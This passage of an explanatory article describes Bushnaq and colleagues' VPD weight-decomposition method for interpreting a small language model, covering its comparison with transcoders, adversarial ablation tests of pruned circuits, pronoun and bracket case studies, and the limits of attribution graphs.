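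The decomposition also fails when masks are chosen adversarially. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can make the model's predictions far worse than that.

Bushnaq and colleagues could apply the same method to attention and MLP layers. Unexpectedly, most query and key subcomponents in the second layer have weight in all six heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each necessary at 97% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on it. In this model,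 then, a circuit with whole heads as nodes would split one mechanism across several nodes.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring the increase in loss. They counted active units in three ways, because a VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, while a cross-layer latent writes to several layers. By all three counts, VPD increased the loss least for any given number of active units.

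This comparison favoured VPD, which is trained on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared. They report that VPD still did reasonably well on an objective it wasn't trained on, while the transcoders tended to do well only on their training objective.

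Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how easy the units are to interpret. They showed a language model texts that activate a unit, along with one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. For this comparison, they ignored importance values below 0.1, which greatly improved VPD's score.

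The clearest difference was in feature splitting, the problem that gave one of Drori's latents 169 connections. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they had, whether that was 4,000 or 32,000. VPD gains nothing from splitting, because the specialised subcomponents that an input doesn't need can still be present, with masks of any value up to 1, and together they would spoil the output.

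### Six subcomponents or 150?

To find circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues prune the decomposed model for a particular prediction. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They freeze the subcomponents and train new importance values for this prompt, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while making "her" likely. An edge from subcomponent s to a later subcomponent t has the strength

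(rate at which t's activation changes with s's) · (s's activation) · (s's importance).

They block gradients through all other subcomponents, so the first factor measures only the direct effect. If that factor is 0.5, the activation is 4 and the importance is 1, the edge has a strength of 2.

They pruned the subcomponents for the prompt twice. The first search used the importance values directly as masks, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, and it kept six subcomponents. The second used random and adversarial masks and kept 150. The table gives the probability of "her" in each graph under different treatments of the other subcomponents.

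| Treatment of subcomponents outside the graph | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed together, with importance values as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to explain. Four of its subcomponents form a route that carries the information that "princess" is female. Two in the first MLP layer pass it to the last attention layer, which copies it from "princess" to "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this route from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other two subcomponents, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb "lost" and raise the score of a pronoun.

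Both routes are also the two strongest in the larger graph, so the small graph isn't simply made up. It even produces "her" after "The lady lost", but it is misleading because the other subcomponents matter too. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress other routes that would produce a different word. They don't try to explain the full graph of 150.

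Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the experiment with "The prince lost his crown". The graph from adversarial pruning had 160 subcomponents and included 95 of the 150 from the first prompt, at the same positions. Without the adversary, pruning again found six. When they ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns by default.

A second case study, in which the model must close an angle bracket, shows how the choice of masks affects conclusions about a single layer. After "< u , v", the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents through which the second attention layer writes its output lowers this to 0.015, so the model needs them. Removing the same subcomponents from a graph found by adversarial pruning lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks. But if everything outside the graph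 is removed too, as in the standard test of a circuit, the probability stays at about 1, so that test would miss the layer's role.

Adversarial pruning gives a fuller account, but 150 subcomponents may still not be the right answer. Graphs pruned without an adversary often score much better than the model, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a sign of unfaithfulness. Their larger graph also scores better, raising the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1 when everything outside it is removed. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, the pruning rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's own predictions, so it does not push the graph to reproduce the model's uncertainty. The adversary also took only four steps in this experiment, yet it lowered the larger graph's probability to 0.443.

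### Doubts about earlier circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research on finding subnetworks, because researchers usually ablate everything outside the subnetwork at once. They think subnetworks found with learned masks are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation, and are therefore unlikely to show what the original model does. Random ablation may not be enough either. When they pruned subcomponents on the princess prompt using random masks but no adversary, 14 remained, and adversarial masks again reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

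Drori's circuit for a nonsense task and the IOI circuit's failure on the hardest completeness tests both support the general concern. But Bushnaq and colleagues ran their adversary only on their own decomposition, not on circuits from ACDC or Edge Pruning, which replace activations with values from other prompts instead of shrinking weights. Adversarial masks can also combine many tiny effects, as in the example with 100 parts, so a failure against them doesn't show how much any one omitted part contributes.

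Editing a subcomponent tests its role more directly. Six subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond almost only to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one of them so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", a surprised face, and the edit had the intended effect. Conventional fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples produced the change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately picked an easy case. Even so, they predicted the effect of the edit from what the subcomponent appeared to do, without training on examples of the new behaviour.

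### Flow of influence and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues call their circuits attribution graphs and distinguish them from computational graphs. A computational graph specifies how to calculate each node from the nodes before it, so someone could use it to run the model. An attribution graph shows where influence flows on one prompt, but not what happens if an earlier node takes a different value, and nobody could compute the model's output from it alone. For example, if an attention head already gives one token 99.9% of its attention, a small change to the query hardly matters, so the edge looks weak, but removing the query's source altogether could redirect the attention.

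Interactions between subcomponents can also be complicated even when few are active. With 205 subcomponents active at a token, there are almost 21,000 pairs. Unlike a neuron in a weight-sparse transformer, a subcomponent can read from every coordinate of its input and write to every coordinate of its output. Subcomponents before an MLP layer's nonlinear function can affect the same neurons, so their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

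Bushnaq and colleagues report preliminary evidence, which they describe as far from definitive, that these interactions in MLP layers are simpler than they could have been, although training didn't select for this directly. They suspect that ablation encourages simpler interactions, because many subcomponents can't easily be removed freely if they interact strongly. Penalising the number of important subcomponents shortens the list of weights the model uses on an input, but they acknowledge that a short list of weights isn't the same as a short description of the computation.

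### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust to adversarial ablation, and think a better search for harmful masks would help. But they don't want complete robustness. In a model with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still produce a little interference, and an adversary can choose masks that make these small effects add up. Ruling out every such case would require the explanation to include parts that hardly matter in practice.

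They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that a researcher might realistically perform. This is sensible for editing a model, where the researcher knows which change to test. It is less helpful for combining explanations of many prompts into an account of the whole model, which was one reason for requiring robustness. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

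Bushnaq and colleagues have applied VPD in detail to only one small language model. Its importance values are also nearly binary, although subcomponents affect the output to different degrees. They propose predicting how much each subcomponent matters, so that a researcher could choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one.

Finally, a mechanism may need several subcomponents, possibly in different matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token. This can miss mechanisms that work across tokens, such as induction, where the query and key subcomponents may never be important at the same token.

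The grouping also happens after training, so the adversary can separate subcomponents that belong together. In the earlier example, the contributions of +3 and −3 both counted as important because removing only one changed the score. If they formed a single component, the adversary would have to shrink them by the same amount, so the score would always be 1 and the component would count as unimportant.
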